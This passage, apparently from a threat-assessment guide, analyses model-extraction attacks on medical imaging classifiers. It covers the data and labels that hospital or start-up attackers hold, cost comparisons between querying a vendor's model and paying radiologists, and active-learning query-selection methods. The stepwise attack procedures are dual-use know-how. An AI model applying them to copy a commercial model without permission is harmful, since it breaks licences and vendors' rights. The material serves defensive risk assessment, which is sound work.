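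PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) confirms that the ban on sharing covers sending the data through APIs (the interfaces through which programs reach online services) or using it on online platforms. It strongly recommends running models locally, but says that if researchers use a cloud service anyway, the service must not keep the data, train on it or let any employee view it. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) was more permissive and suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service with human review switched off.

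Language models prompted both notices, but a diagnostic classifier on a vendor's server is also a third-party online service. A vendor that keeps the scans it reads would not meet the 2025 conditions. If the classifier runs on the attacker's own computer, the images never leave that computer, but the limit to scientific research would still rule out copying a product to sell it. De-identifying the images doesn't remove the restriction, because it comes from a contract as well as from privacy law.

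Researchers who test extraction with MIMIC-CXR normally train the target themselves and keep everything on their own machines, which the agreement allows. The same attack on a hosted commercial product would break the agreement. Someone willing to steal a model may also be willing to do that, but it makes the attack riskier for a hospital or company that has signed under its own name. An assessment that relies on "public data" should therefore separate images that anyone can download and submit from images that an attacker could submit only by breaking an agreement.

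### Why labels are scarce

Most medical labels need a specialist's time. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) say in *Dataset Collections* that carefully prepared datasets stay small because they need radiologists' annotations. Even in the competition tasks that Reinke and colleagues studied, the median number of annotators per case was two, and organisers reported using experts in only 47% of tasks. What specialists charge also determines whether querying the target model is cheaper than paying for labels.

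Specialists also disagree about labels. Suppose two radiologists each label 1,000 scans "cancer" or "no cancer" and give different answers on 100. One of them must be wrong on each of those 100 scans, so their average error rate is at least 5%, and higher if they are both wrong on any of the others. An attacker with labels from only one of them could not reliably tell a 93% accurate model from a 95% accurate one. Reinke and colleagues found that 74% of tasks came with no figures on how much readers varied.

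For some diseases, even a unanimous reading isn't enough to establish the label. A radiologist can call a gallbladder suspicious on ultrasound, but confirming cancer requires a biopsy or examining the organ after surgery. Doctors rarely take tissue from patients who look healthy, so a reliable "no cancer" label may require a year or more of follow-up. The biopsied cases are also unrepresentative because doctors chose them for looking suspicious.

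A hospital has an advantage in getting labels because many of its patients return. For scans that are several years old, it may already hold a biopsy result or a later scan that settles the diagnosis. These records are often in a separate pathology system or in free-text reports, and someone has to link them to the right image, so the hospital lacks labels partly because staff don't have time to retrieve them. A start-up that bought de-identified scans without outcomes can't look up the diagnoses. If the vendor trained its classifier on confirmed diagnoses, its outputs carry some of that information, but they are still predictions and include the classifier's mistakes.

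Public labels save an attacker work but are hard to check. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a standard for documenting medical images, scored four well-known public datasets on how well they record where their labels came from. The average was 0.4 out of 5. Three of the datasets, including the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, have no record of where individual labels came from, so an attacker who relies on them can't tell which labels came from an experienced reader.

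### The four grades of data in medicine

The grades introduced earlier describe how closely the attacker's images match the target's training images. The table applies them to a hypothetical classifier that detects tuberculosis on adults' chest X-rays and was trained on data from one country's screening programme.

| Grade | Example | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Other X-rays from the same programme, taken in the same clinics | A clinic that supplied the training images |
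| Problem-domain data | Adults' chest X-rays from a hospital in another country | Most paying hospitals, a competitor with a hospital partner, and users of public datasets |
| Non-problem-domain data | Holiday photographs | Anyone |
| Data-free | Random noise, or X-rays that a generator produces | Anyone with the technical skill |

*A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example from outside medicine. For a model trained to recognise pedestrian crossings in European images, images of crossings in America and Asia are problem-domain data, and ImageNet photographs are non-problem-domain data.

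A paying hospital usually holds problem-domain data, because the vendor trained the classifier on other hospitals' patients. This difference need not hurt a hospital that wants to stop paying fees, since it needs a substitute that works on its own patients, and its archive matches them. The target may be less accurate on those patients than in the vendor's published tests. For this attacker, an assessor should measure the substitute's accuracy on the hospital's scans as well as on the vendor's.

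Researchers disagree about the boundaries between the grades. Suppose a developer trains a target model on half of a dataset and gives the attacker the other half. Under the 2023 survey's narrow definition of original data, the attacker's half is problem-domain data. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues call it original data because it is much closer to the training images than another hospital's scans would be. Zhao and colleagues avoid the question by putting all data from "the same or similar distribution" into a single problem-domain class.

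*QUEEN* (2024) defines in-distribution data more broadly than the table does. It counts FEMNIST, a separate collection of handwritten characters, as in-distribution for a target trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. By the same reasoning, another hospital's chest X-rays would be in-distribution for the tuberculosis classifier, although the table lists them as problem-domain data. A vendor could read a result for "in-distribution data" and wrongly conclude that only its own data suppliers could repeat the attack.

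The line between problem-domain and non-problem-domain data is also unclear when a general collection includes some relevant images. Some researchers remove these images, while others keep them and report the overlap. The line is harder to draw in medicine, because hand X-rays come from the same kind of machine and use the same file format as chest X-rays but can't show tuberculosis. Raj and colleagues assume that an attacker would choose public images of the same modality (type of scan). Since that could include both hands and chests, an assessor should also record the body part and disease.

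Some researchers call an attack "data-free" only if the attacker uses no real images at any stage, while others require only that the substitute trains on none. Oliynyk and colleagues use the looser definition because many attacks rely on image generators that someone else trained on real pictures. Under this definition, an attack that queries the target with generated images is data-free even if the attacker needed 20,000 public chest X-rays to train the generator.

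Unnoticed duplicates can raise the grade. Kirchhoff and colleagues gathered 565,000 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and compared their perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that change little when an image is slightly altered. They found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs, involving 65,000 scans, more than a tenth of the collection. Some datasets contain the same scans under different names, and others include older collections. If a vendor trained on one public dataset, an attacker who downloads another may hold some of the same scans. The fingerprints are available online for comparison, though they miss some duplicates.

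The grades also leave out how much data an attacker has. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, rate an attacker's data separately on its overlap with the target's data and on whether there is enough to train a useful model. They write about adversarial examples, but the distinction also suits extraction. The hospital with 100,000 scans and the start-up with 600 might both hold problem-domain data, but they would need very different attacks.

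### Which attackers researchers have studied

Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the 47 papers in their 2025 review by what the attacker knows. Their categories combine the four grades of data, three kinds of output (labels, probabilities, and explanations or gradients), and whether the substitute has the same architecture as the target. This gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ combinations.

A quarter of the combinations had no papers, and more than half had at most three. Three combinations had nearly ten papers each. Problem-domain data was the least studied grade, with four papers, though Oliynyk and colleagues think it may be the most practical case for image classification. Suya and colleagues independently found the same gap in research on adversarial examples, where there was little work on plentiful but only partly matching data, which they call "perhaps the most relevant practical scenario".

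The most plausible medical attackers fall into this gap. A hospital with its own archive and a competitor with a hospital partner both hold problem-domain data, and neither is likely to know the target's architecture. The experiments also used images very different from medical ones, with 45 of the 47 papers using CIFAR-10's small photographs or simple images of handwritten digits or clothing. Results with original data can serve as a rough worst case for a medical classifier. They don't show how much an attacker loses by using another hospital's scans, so an assessor who needs that figure will probably have to measure it.

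### How an attacker can use a small labelled set

Most extraction papers assume that the attacker has no labels. A few hundred would help in four ways.

An attacker who has some labelled images can first train a model on those alone, and its accuracy is the own-labels baseline. Correia-Silva and colleagues trained one network on problem-domain images with their true labels and another on the same images with the target's labels, so that only the source of the labels differed. *The Dark Side* (2022) tested an attacker in chip design who had true labels for 10% of the data. The AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.765 with the attacker's own labels, 0.796 with the target's labels for another 40% of the data, and 0.811 with both. Chip layouts are too unlike medical scans for the size of the gain from combining labels to carry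 over.

The attacker can also use labelled scans as a validation set, to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. Without one, the attacker has to hold back some of the target model's outputs for validation, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting these in the query budget. With a labelled validation set, Raj and colleagues could have trained on the 500 outputs they held back.

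The attacker can then use the first model to choose which images to query. Suppose a clinic has 25,000 scans, of which 250 show the disease, and can make 5,000 queries. If it chose scans at random, it would submit about 50 diseased ones. If its first model ranks 80% of the diseased scans in the top fifth of the archive, the clinic can submit that fifth, which contains 200 of them. It would still want to include some random scans, because a first model misses unusual cases. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) found that extraction with few queries works only sometimes, when the attacker already knows something about the data and can choose informative queries. A small labelled set provides some of that knowledge.

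Finally, true labels allow an independent test of the substitute's accuracy, whereas the target's answers measure only fidelity. A small test is imprecise, however. With 300 scans and a measured accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{300}} \approx 0.04,$$

or about four percentage points either way. If only 30 of those scans show cancer and the substitute finds 24, its detection rate is 80% with a margin of roughly 14 points. A hospital could not safely replace a working product on that evidence. The four uses also compete, because a scan that helped to train or select the model can't give a fair test of it. An attacker with 300 labelled scans has to divide them.

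### An inventory of images and labels

The form below is for a target classifier that detects lung cancer on chest X-rays. Both attackers and their figures are invented. An attacker "may submit" an image if doing so breaks no law or agreement about the images, even if the vendor's contract forbids it.

| | End-user: a hospital with a licence | Competitor: a start-up with one hospital partner |
|---|---|---|
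| Images held | 75,000 from three years of routine work | 600 from its partner and 20,000 from public datasets |
| Images showing the disease | About 750 | 200 from its partner, unknown in the public sets |
| Data grade | Problem-domain, unless the hospital supplied training images | Problem-domain |
| Possible overlap with the target's training images | Unlikely, but the vendor can check its suppliers | Possible through public datasets, so compare fingerprints |
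| Permission to train on the images | Needs ethics approval | Partner's contract covers the 600, and licences allow commercial use of 12,000 public images |
| Images it may submit to the target | New patients' scans, and old ones if the software runs on site | 8,000 public images, and the 600 if the partner agrees |
| Labels held | 300 confirmed by biopsy or follow-up | 600, each from two radiologists, with biopsies for the suspicious cases |
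| Labels it could add | Several thousand, by linking old scans to pathology records | Few without paying specialists |
| Access to the target | Unlimited queries | None, unless its partner has a licence |
| Main shortage | Labels in usable form | Access, and suitable images to submit |
| Attack to test | 25,000 queries with 300 labelled scans | 5,000 queries with 600 labelled scans |

A vendor can fill in much of the first column from its sales records and a conversation with a typical customer. For the second, it can look for public datasets on the disease its classifier covers and read their terms. If an entry is still unknown, the assessor should record a range and test the upper end, since attackers have no reason to publish what data they have.

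If the start-up's partner hospital also buys the target, the form needs a third column for the two together. The hospital could run the queries and the training on its own computers and send the start-up only the finished substitute, so no scan would have to leave the building.

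## Working out whether querying is cheaper than expert labelling

An attacker who already has suitable scans still needs labels, and the target model is only one of several sources. The start-up in the inventory could pay more radiologists to label the scans, and the hospital could search its own records for labels. Querying the target makes economic sense only if its labels are cheaper than those alternatives or produce a better model.

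*Beyond Labeling Oracles*, by Avital Shafran and three colleagues, examines both possibilities for photographs and text. It concludes that the practical threat from extraction is often exaggerated, because the attacker's costs are comparable to the developer's. Medical labels usually cost far more than labels for photographs, so an assessor has to redo the paper's cost comparison with medical prices.

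### A model of the attacker's costs

Shafran and colleagues divide the cost of a model into collecting data, labelling it and training. Their formula covers the first two. A developer who uses $n$ examples, each costing $p$ to label and $c$ to collect, spends $n(p+c)$. An attacker who makes $n_a$ queries at price $p_a$, with images that cost $c_a$ each to collect, spends $n_a(p_a+c_a)$. If the copy is as accurate as the target, extraction pays when

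$$n_a(p_a+c_a) < n(p+c).$$

They apply this to the 60,000 photographs of CIFAR-10, which anyone could collect from the internet almost for free. Labelling them all would cost $2,400 at Amazon's rate of 4 cents each. A data-free attack that needs 20 million queries has no collection costs either, so it pays only if a query costs less than $2,400 ÷ 20,000,000, or $0.00012. An attacker who instead queries with 3,000 real photographs breaks even at $2,400 ÷ 3,000, or $0.80. (The paper attributes the $2,400 to Google, whose labelling service would actually have charged $2,000. The break-even prices would then be $0.0001 and $0.67.)

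The figure of 20 million queries is out of date. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) describes an attack that used 0.5% as many queries as a classical data-free attack and was more than 50 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Applied to 20 million queries, that reduction would leave 100,000 and raise the break-even price to 2.4 cents each. Oliynyk and colleagues used 45,000 generated images to make copies that were 74% to 79% accurate. Their break-even price would be about 5 cents, but only for someone willing to accept a much worse model than $2,400 of labels would produce.

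The $0.80 figure overstates what a query is worth to the attacker, for a similar reason. It compares the price of 3,000 queries with the price of labelling all 60,000 photographs, but the experiments below show that the two don't produce equally good models. A fairer comparison uses the same 3,000 photographs for both, and Amazon's workers would label those for $120. A query is then worth 4 cents, unless the copy learns more from the target's answers than it would from ordinary labels.

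### What attackers gained from the target

Shafran and colleagues studied how much an attacker learns from a model's answers by attacking two main targets. One was a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other was a model for MNLI, a text benchmark that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their baseline attacker held a random subset of the target's own training data, queried the target with only those examples, and trained on the probabilities it returned.

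| Share of the training data held | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| The target itself | 95.54% | 83.64% |

The researchers then let the attacker add unrelated queries until the total equalled the size of the original training set. For the photograph classifier, these were random noise, pictures of house numbers, or photographs from a different collection. An attacker with 1% of the training data improved by up to 50%, but one with half the data improved by at most 1.4%. Choosing queries carefully also has limited effect. The researchers cite work on active learning, in which a program chooses the most informative examples to label. The best methods gained up to 7% with a twentieth of CIFAR-10 and up to 5% with a tenth.

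In another experiment, three copies were trained on the same images, one with the target's probabilities as labels, one with its hard labels and one with the true labels. All three were almost equally accurate, and with 30% of the training data they also learned at about the same speed. Tests on three more image collections, of indoor scenes, birds and everyday objects, gave the same result.

Receiving probabilities instead of hard labels helped attackers who had very little relevant data. With 1% of the photographs plus random noise, it raised the copy's accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the photographs, it raised accuracy only from 81.31% to 82.56%.

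### A target that misleads outside its domain

Pictures of house numbers can help someone copy a classifier of animals and vehicles. Shafran and colleagues explain why with a classifier that separates two classes by a straight line. Two points on the line are enough to draw it, even if both lie far from the region where people use the classifier. If the line bends outside that region, points there no longer show where it runs inside.

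To measure how much attackers depend on this effect, the researchers altered their targets so that the answers to unrelated queries became useless. The altered target handles each query in three steps:

1. It computes its normal answer and checks how confident that answer is.
2. If the confidence is above a threshold, it returns the normal answer.
3. Otherwise it finds the most similar of several reference points taken from the training data, swaps that point's class for a different one, and returns realistic-looking probabilities based on the wrong class.

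Similar images share a reference point, so the false answers form a consistent pattern, and the attacker's model uses part of its capacity to learn that pattern. Against these targets, the accuracy of copies trained with unrelated queries fell close to that of the baseline attacker's copies, which used none, and sometimes below it. The effect was weaker for some text queries, since even nonsensical strings of real words share much of their vocabulary with real sentences.

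The experiment explains why unrelated images work, but it doesn't show that they fail against ordinary products. A normal classifier lacks this alteration, so its answers to unrelated images still reveal information about it. The alteration also harms honest users, because the target's confidence is sometimes low on genuine images. In the setting that best separated the two kinds of query, a confidence threshold of 90% cut the target's accuracy from 95.5% to 84.1%, and a threshold of 95% cut it to 60.4%. The researchers present the method as a measuring tool and say turning it into a defence would take more work.

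### Whether the target is only a labelling oracle

Shafran and colleagues argue that an attacker without relevant images needs either a huge number of queries or a target whose answers to unrelated images are informative. They add that an attacker with plenty of relevant images gains little from unrelated ones and could train an equally good model on true labels. This second attacker would use the target only to label images, which crowdworkers may do for less. They accept that medicine may be an exception, since medical data will probably cost more to collect and label.

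Only the labelling cost matters to someone choosing between querying and paying experts, because both routes need the same scans. The argument therefore depends on whether true labels are as useful as the target's answers, and research on distillation suggests they often aren't. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared students that learned from a teacher model's outputs with students of the same architecture that learned from true labels. For every dataset and architecture tested, the teacher's outputs produced the better student whenever the student had less data than the teacher, and an attacker usually has less data than the target was trained on.

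*A Label is Worth a Thousand Images in Dataset Distillation* (2024) found that student models rely more on the information in probabilities when they have less data. With all 200 probabilities for each image, about ten images per class were enough to recover the teacher fully. A medical classifier that outputs "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis" gives only one probability, so the benefit is likely to be smaller, and it disappears if the product returns hard labels.

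The design of the oracle experiments may also explain part of the disagreement. The baseline attacker queried the target with the target's own training images. A network usually classifies those almost perfectly and with near certainty, so its probabilities, its hard labels and the true labels are nearly identical, and copies trained on each were unlikely to differ much. The target would be less certain about a hospital's scans, which it has not seen before, so its probabilities would be more informative. It would also make more mistakes, so its hard labels would be less accurate. Raj and colleagues warn that hard labels for scans from outside the target's distribution may carry little meaningful information.

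Copies were less accurate in experiments where the attacker queried with images from another source. Oliynyk and colleagues made copies with 5,000 queries, starting from ImageNet weights, that were about 89% accurate with original data and 80% to 84% accurate with problem-domain photographs. Both results beat the 79.21% that Shafran's attacker reached with a similar number of original images, but querying the target contributed little to that advantage. Copies that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch on the same number of CIFAR-10 photographs reached only about 72%, and an attacker with its own expert labels could also start from the ImageNet weights, which are public.

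The true labels of CIFAR-10 are also more reliable than any labels most medical attackers can buy. Radiologists make mistakes, and the target model is sometimes more accurate. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening* (Raval, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) pooled published results for the Indian product qXR and for radiologists. qXR detected 90.2% of tuberculosis cases and correctly cleared 68.2% of people without the disease. Radiologists detected 88.7% and cleared 49.6%, though their figures come from a single study. A competitor training a tuberculosis classifier might therefore get better labels from qXR than from a radiologist.

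The term "labelling oracle" fairly describes a product that returns hard labels to a hospital with plenty of scans, but it understates what a start-up with 600 scans could learn from a product that returns scores. Even where the term fits, a source of labels is valuable when labels are expensive, so the question is whether querying costs less than expert labelling.

### A medical break-even example

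Suppose an attacker holds 5,000 scans and wants two experts to read each one. At illustrative prices of $3 per expert reading and $2 per query, expert labels would cost $30,000 and querying the target once per scan would cost $10,000. Querying would therefore save $20,000 before fixed costs.

For other cases, let $n$ be the number of images, $r$ the number of expert readings per image, $e$ the price of a reading and $q$ the price of a query. $F$ is any fixed cost that querying adds and expert labelling doesn't. Then

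$$\text{saving} = n(re - q) - F,$$

and querying is cheaper as long as

$$q < re - \frac{F}{n}.$$

The formula treats an answer from the target as being as good as the expert readings it replaces. An assessor who doubts that can reduce $r$. For example, a target about as reliable as one radiologist replaces only one reading, even if the attacker would have preferred two.

| Change to the example | Saving from querying |
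|---|---|
| No change | $20,000 |
| Three readings per image | $35,000 |
| One reading per image | $5,000 |
| One reading per image, and queries at $4 | −$5,000 |
| Two readings per image, and queries at $8 | −$10,000 |
| Fixed costs of $25,000 | −$5,000 |
| Fixed costs of $25,000, and 10,000 images | $15,000 |

The fixed costs of querying include negotiating access, satisfying privacy rules, writing software to submit scans and collect answers, and the risk of being caught. $F$ is these costs minus the fixed costs of expert labelling. A competitor has to de-identify its scans whether it shows them to the target or to outside radiologists, so de-identification adds to $F$ only if querying makes it more expensive. Set-up costs for expert labelling, such as recruiting readers and writing their instructions, reduce $F$.

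Legal risk can outweigh the savings from querying. If discovery would cost a company $1 million in damages and lost business, a 2% chance of discovery has an expected cost of $20,000, which cancels the entire saving in the example. An anonymous outsider has less to lose but would save only $400 with 100 queries. A customer with 25,000 scans would save $100,000 at the same prices, so the query budget affects the motive for copying the model as well as the quality of the copy.

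### What an expert label costs

Real prices for medical labels are hard to find. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that researchers rarely report how long each image took to label and almost never report what a complete round of labelling cost. An assessor can instead use the price of a clinical reading or multiply labelling time by an hourly wage, but the two methods give very different answers.

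Raval and colleagues put the cost of a radiologist's clinical reading of a chest X-ray in Indian public clinics at $1.21, including data entry and printing. In the United States, Medicare pays $25.85 for a one-view chest X-ray under the *2026 Final Medicare National Fee Schedule*, of which $8.47 is for the reading and the rest for taking the image. National Diagnostic Imaging advertises remote readings by American radiologists from $12 per study (*Request Teleradiology Prices Or Radiology Reading Rates*). An assessor should check that a fee covers only the reading, because some, such as the German private fee of about €16.32 for a chest X-ray in *Valuing diagnostic AI*, also cover taking the image.

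A radiologist reading an image for clinical purposes looks for every abnormality, writes a report and takes responsibility for it, whereas a labeller may only have to click "fracture" or "no fracture". In *Learning rate of students detecting and annotating pediatric wrist fractures*, which compared students with paediatric radiologists, marking up a child's wrist X-ray took 21.8 seconds on average. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, a label that takes this long costs 91 cents, and the $3 in the example would pay for 72 seconds.

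For such simple tasks, saving labelling time is a weak reason to copy a classifier. Reading 5,000 images twice at 21.8 seconds per reading would take one person about 61 hours, or less than two weeks' work. CT scans take longer to label because each contains many images. If a specialist needs ten minutes per scan, labelling 5,000 scans would take 833 hours and, at the same assumed wage, cost $125,000.

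### What a query costs in practice

Query prices vary even more, mainly because of how vendors charge. Raval and colleagues report that qXR costs 25 rupees (about 30 cents) per scan in India, or 36 cents with internet and printing. *The PACSman Pontificates*, a column on the radiology trade site AuntMinnie, reports a common industry view that AI should cost less than $5 per X-ray and less than $20 per CT scan. An older AuntMinnie article, *Business models emerge for AI in medical imaging*, gives a typical price of about $200 per scan for software that analyses brain images. At that price, 5,000 queries would cost $1 million, and almost any expert would be cheaper.

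Many customers pay by the year. According to *Radiology AI and sustainability paradox*, a licence for one radiology application costs roughly €10,000 to €100,000 annually. A competitor that bought one only to label 5,000 scans would pay €2 to €20 per scan. A hospital with an unlimited licence, like the ones the Clinton Health Access Initiative negotiated for tuberculosis software, pays nothing for additional queries.

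Other subscriptions are priced by volume. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* lists several products whose price varies with the number of analyses, so a hospital that submitted its whole archive might have to pay more. One vendor, AZmed, bases its annual price on the number of trauma examinations and offers a free trial. In RSNA's *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, radiologists advise hospitals to seek fixed prices instead of paying per use. Fixed prices would reduce what a hospital pays for extra queries, including any it makes to copy the product.

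The table applies the formula to 5,000 chest X-rays, using real prices where available and no fixed costs. Two of the prices are assumptions. The $5 per query is the upper limit from the trade column, and the 91 cents per label comes from applying the wrist X-ray calculation to chest X-rays.

| Case | Expert label | Query | Saving, one reading | Saving, two readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, software that charges per scan | $1.21 | $0.36 | $4,250 | $10,300 |
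| India, unlimited licence already paid | $1.21 | $0 | $6,050 | $12,100 |
| Pakistan, software used at very low volume | $0.93 | $2.28 | −$6,750 | −$2,100 |
| United States, clinical reading at Medicare's rate | $8.47 | $5.00 | $17,350 | $59,700 |
| United States, quick label at $150 an hour | $0.91 | $5.00 | −$20,450 | −$15,900 |

The Pakistani row uses the prices that Bashir and colleagues calculated for community screening, including the CAD4TB price at the lowest volume. At the highest volume, CAD4TB cost only 25 cents per screen. Software with a large upfront cost is a cheap way to label scans only for someone who has many of them.

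The American rows differ only in what the attacker pays the expert, but that difference reverses the result. Querying a $5 product saves a company money if it would otherwise have to buy full clinical readings, but not if it can hire radiologists by the hour to click through X-rays. An assessor should therefore find out how quickly an expert can label the particular finding before pricing the label.

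All the savings in the table are below $60,000, and in India and Pakistan they are at most about $12,000. For a simple X-ray finding, saving on labels is by itself only a weak reason for a company to risk a lawsuit. The reason is stronger for tasks that need long specialist readings. For the ten-minute CT scan, two readings of 5,000 scans would cost $250,000, while querying them at $20 each would cost $100,000.

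### Labels that a hospital already holds

The formula assumes that the alternative to querying is paying someone to look at each image again. But a hospital usually has a radiologist's written report for every old scan, and language models can now turn those reports into labels cheaply.

The difficult part is recognising what a report rules out, since a phrase such as "no evidence of dissection" mentions a disease the patient doesn't have. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested this on 6,000 reports from three branches of a Taiwanese hospital. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat did the task for $0.018 per report, with an F1-score (a combined measure of missed and false detections, where 1 is perfect) of 0.974. Small models trained on human labels scored up to 0.985.

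Labelling the 4,200 training reports with the model cost $76.40 in fees and took 6 to 12 hours of an expert's time to write the instructions. Labelling them by hand would have taken 63 to 126 hours. The model was cheaper at any expert wage above $1.50 an hour. At the same rate, the fees for 5,000 reports would be about $91, compared with $10,000 for queries in the illustrative example.

Weng and colleagues labelled phrases in text, so their scores don't show how accurate the resulting image labels would be. A label taken from a report also repeats any mistake the radiologist made. Privacy rules may stop a hospital from sending reports to OpenAI, but it could run a model on its own computers. Gemma 4, whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.957.

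The hospital in the inventory had 75,000 scans and only 300 confirmed labels, but if its reports mention the disease, it could use them to label most of the archive without querying the target. The target's answers would then help only if they were more accurate than the reports or covered findings that radiologists don't routinely mention. A competitor that buys scans without reports can't do this, so the target's labels are more useful to the competitor, even though the hospital can get those labels more easily.

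### Validation and certification

Turning a trained copy into a medical product also requires clinical evidence, certification and monitoring, which cost the same whether the training labels came from experts or from the target. These costs don't change which option is cheaper, but they make the saving a smaller share of the total. If validation and certification cost $500,000 (another illustrative figure), the company in the first example would spend $530,000 with expert labels and $510,000 with queries, a saving of less than 4%.

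A company that copies a classifier by querying it still needs experts, because a regulator will want to know how accurate the copy is, rather than how often it agrees with the original. Testing the copy on 1,000 scans, with three expert readings per scan at $3 each, would add $9,000 to the company's costs. The test would cost much more if the reference standard were a biopsy or a year of follow-up.

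The $500,000 is difficult to replace with a real figure. Oliynyk and colleagues call the price of creating a model from scratch an open question, which also makes it hard to judge whether an attack is worth its cost. Even lawful buyers struggle to total the costs. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) lists engineering, validation, oversight and rights to clinical data among the costs of hospital AI that are hard to capture. A vendor assessing its own product has better information because it knows how much it spent on labels and on everything else. If labels were a small share of the total, a competitor would save little by stealing them.

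For a hospital that wants a copy for its own use, licensing the original may cost less than maintaining the copy. Under the Clinton Health Access Initiative agreements, licensing for ten X-ray units costs at most $28,500 a year, and even one part-time engineer to maintain a copy could cost more.

At €100,000 a year for each application, a large hospital group has a much better reason to stop paying. Siegel, one of the radiologists in the RSNA article, expects that large healthcare networks able to build or adapt models with their own data will probably improve both cost-effectiveness and reliability. Such a network could lawfully train a model on labels from its own reports instead of extracting the vendor's.

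## How a small labelled dataset shapes the attack

Most published attacks are designed for an attacker who has no labels and no medical images. An assessor who copies one of them unchanged will misjudge the threat from a hospital or medical start-up, which can choose its queries better and can also learn from scans it never submits to the target model.

### Choosing which images to query

The simplest method is to submit images at random. Orekondy and colleagues did this in *Knockoff Nets*, sending 60,000 photographs to targets that returned probabilities. Against a bird classifier with 76.5% accuracy, a copy trained on random ImageNet photographs reached 68.0%. Their adaptive method, which learns from the target's answers which categories of photograph to submit more often, raised the copy's accuracy to 69.7%.

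The adaptive method didn't help Orekondy and colleagues against their one medical target, which graded diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) on a five-point scale. The target was 58.1% accurate. The copy trained with random ImageNet photographs was 47.7% accurate, and the copy trained with adaptively chosen ones was 44.6% accurate. Orekondy and colleagues explain that the target's predictions were confident for every photograph, so they gave little guidance on what to submit next. With 1,000 test images, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the difference between the two copies may be partly chance.

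Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, used active learning instead, so that the attacker's half-trained substitute chooses the next images. Their attack works in rounds:

1. The attacker submits a random starting set and trains a first substitute on the answers.
2. The substitute predicts class probabilities for all the images the attacker has not yet submitted.
3. A selection rule picks the next batch from those predictions.
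4. The attacker submits the batch, adds the answers to the training set and trains a new substitute.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the query budget runs out.

Pal and colleagues used 10% of the query budget for the starting set and 20% for validation. With 5,000 queries and ten rounds, that leaves 350 queries per round. An attacker with a few hundred labelled scans could use those for the starting and validation sets instead, and use the whole budget to query chosen images.

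Two common selection rules are uncertainty and k-center. Uncertainty selection takes the images with the highest entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the substitute's probability for class $j$. Entropy is highest when the substitute assigns every class the same probability. K-center selection repeatedly adds the image whose probabilities are furthest from those of the nearest image already chosen.

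Suppose an attacker has submitted one scan, which its substitute model scores as 0.90 normal, 0.05 benign and 0.05 malignant. The attacker can submit two of the following five scans.

| Scan | Normal | Benign | Malignant | Entropy | Squared distance from the submitted scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 1.45 |
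| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Uncertainty selection picks A and B, but their scores are so similar that the second answer may add little to the first. K-center picks C, then D, which is far from both C and the submitted scan. For a product with only two classes, k-center spreads the queries across the range of scores. Both rules depend on the substitute's predictions, so they work badly while the substitute is poor.

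Pal and colleagues tested the rules with ImageNet photographs as queries and hard labels as answers. The table gives the fidelity of copies of two targets, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on traffic signs.

| Target | Queries | Random | Uncertainty | K-center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75% | 63.36% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 71.38% | 72.99% | 72.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82% | 76.75% | 78.26% |
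| Traffic signs | 10,000 | 67.72% | 67.30% | 70.89% |
| Traffic signs | 20,000 | 79.49% | 80.07% | 83.59% |
| Traffic signs | 30,000 | 83.84% | 85.49% | 85.93% |

Across all the image experiments, uncertainty selection did worse than random selection in 6 of 15 cases, and k-center selection did worse in 1. The type of output the target returned mattered much more. When the target returned probabilities, the fidelity of the k-center copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 64.20% to 77.29% with the same 10,000 queries.

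More recent results suggest that selection matters even less to an attacker who already has relevant images. In the 2025 experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, selection raised fidelity by only 0.5 to 1.3 points when the attacker had problem-domain photographs and 1,000 to 20,000 queries. With synthetic images, active learning raised fidelity by 3 to 5 points at 10,000 queries but sometimes lowered it at 1,000 and 5,000. They suspect that the starting set was too small for the substitute to identify valuable images.

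Random choice is therefore a reasonable default for a test with 5,000 queries, unless the disease is rare. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so a random sample contains plenty of each. In the earlier clinic example, ranking the archive with a first model would find four times as many diseased scans as random choice. None of these experiments measured how much the extra diseased scans help, so an assessor should test both random choice and ranking if the product accepts old scans.

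### Learning from unqueried images

A hospital with 75,000 scans and 25,000 queries can also train its substitute model on the 50,000 scans it doesn't query, using semi-supervised learning. Those scans have no labels, but the substitute can still learn from them what scans of this kind look like and which ones resemble each other.

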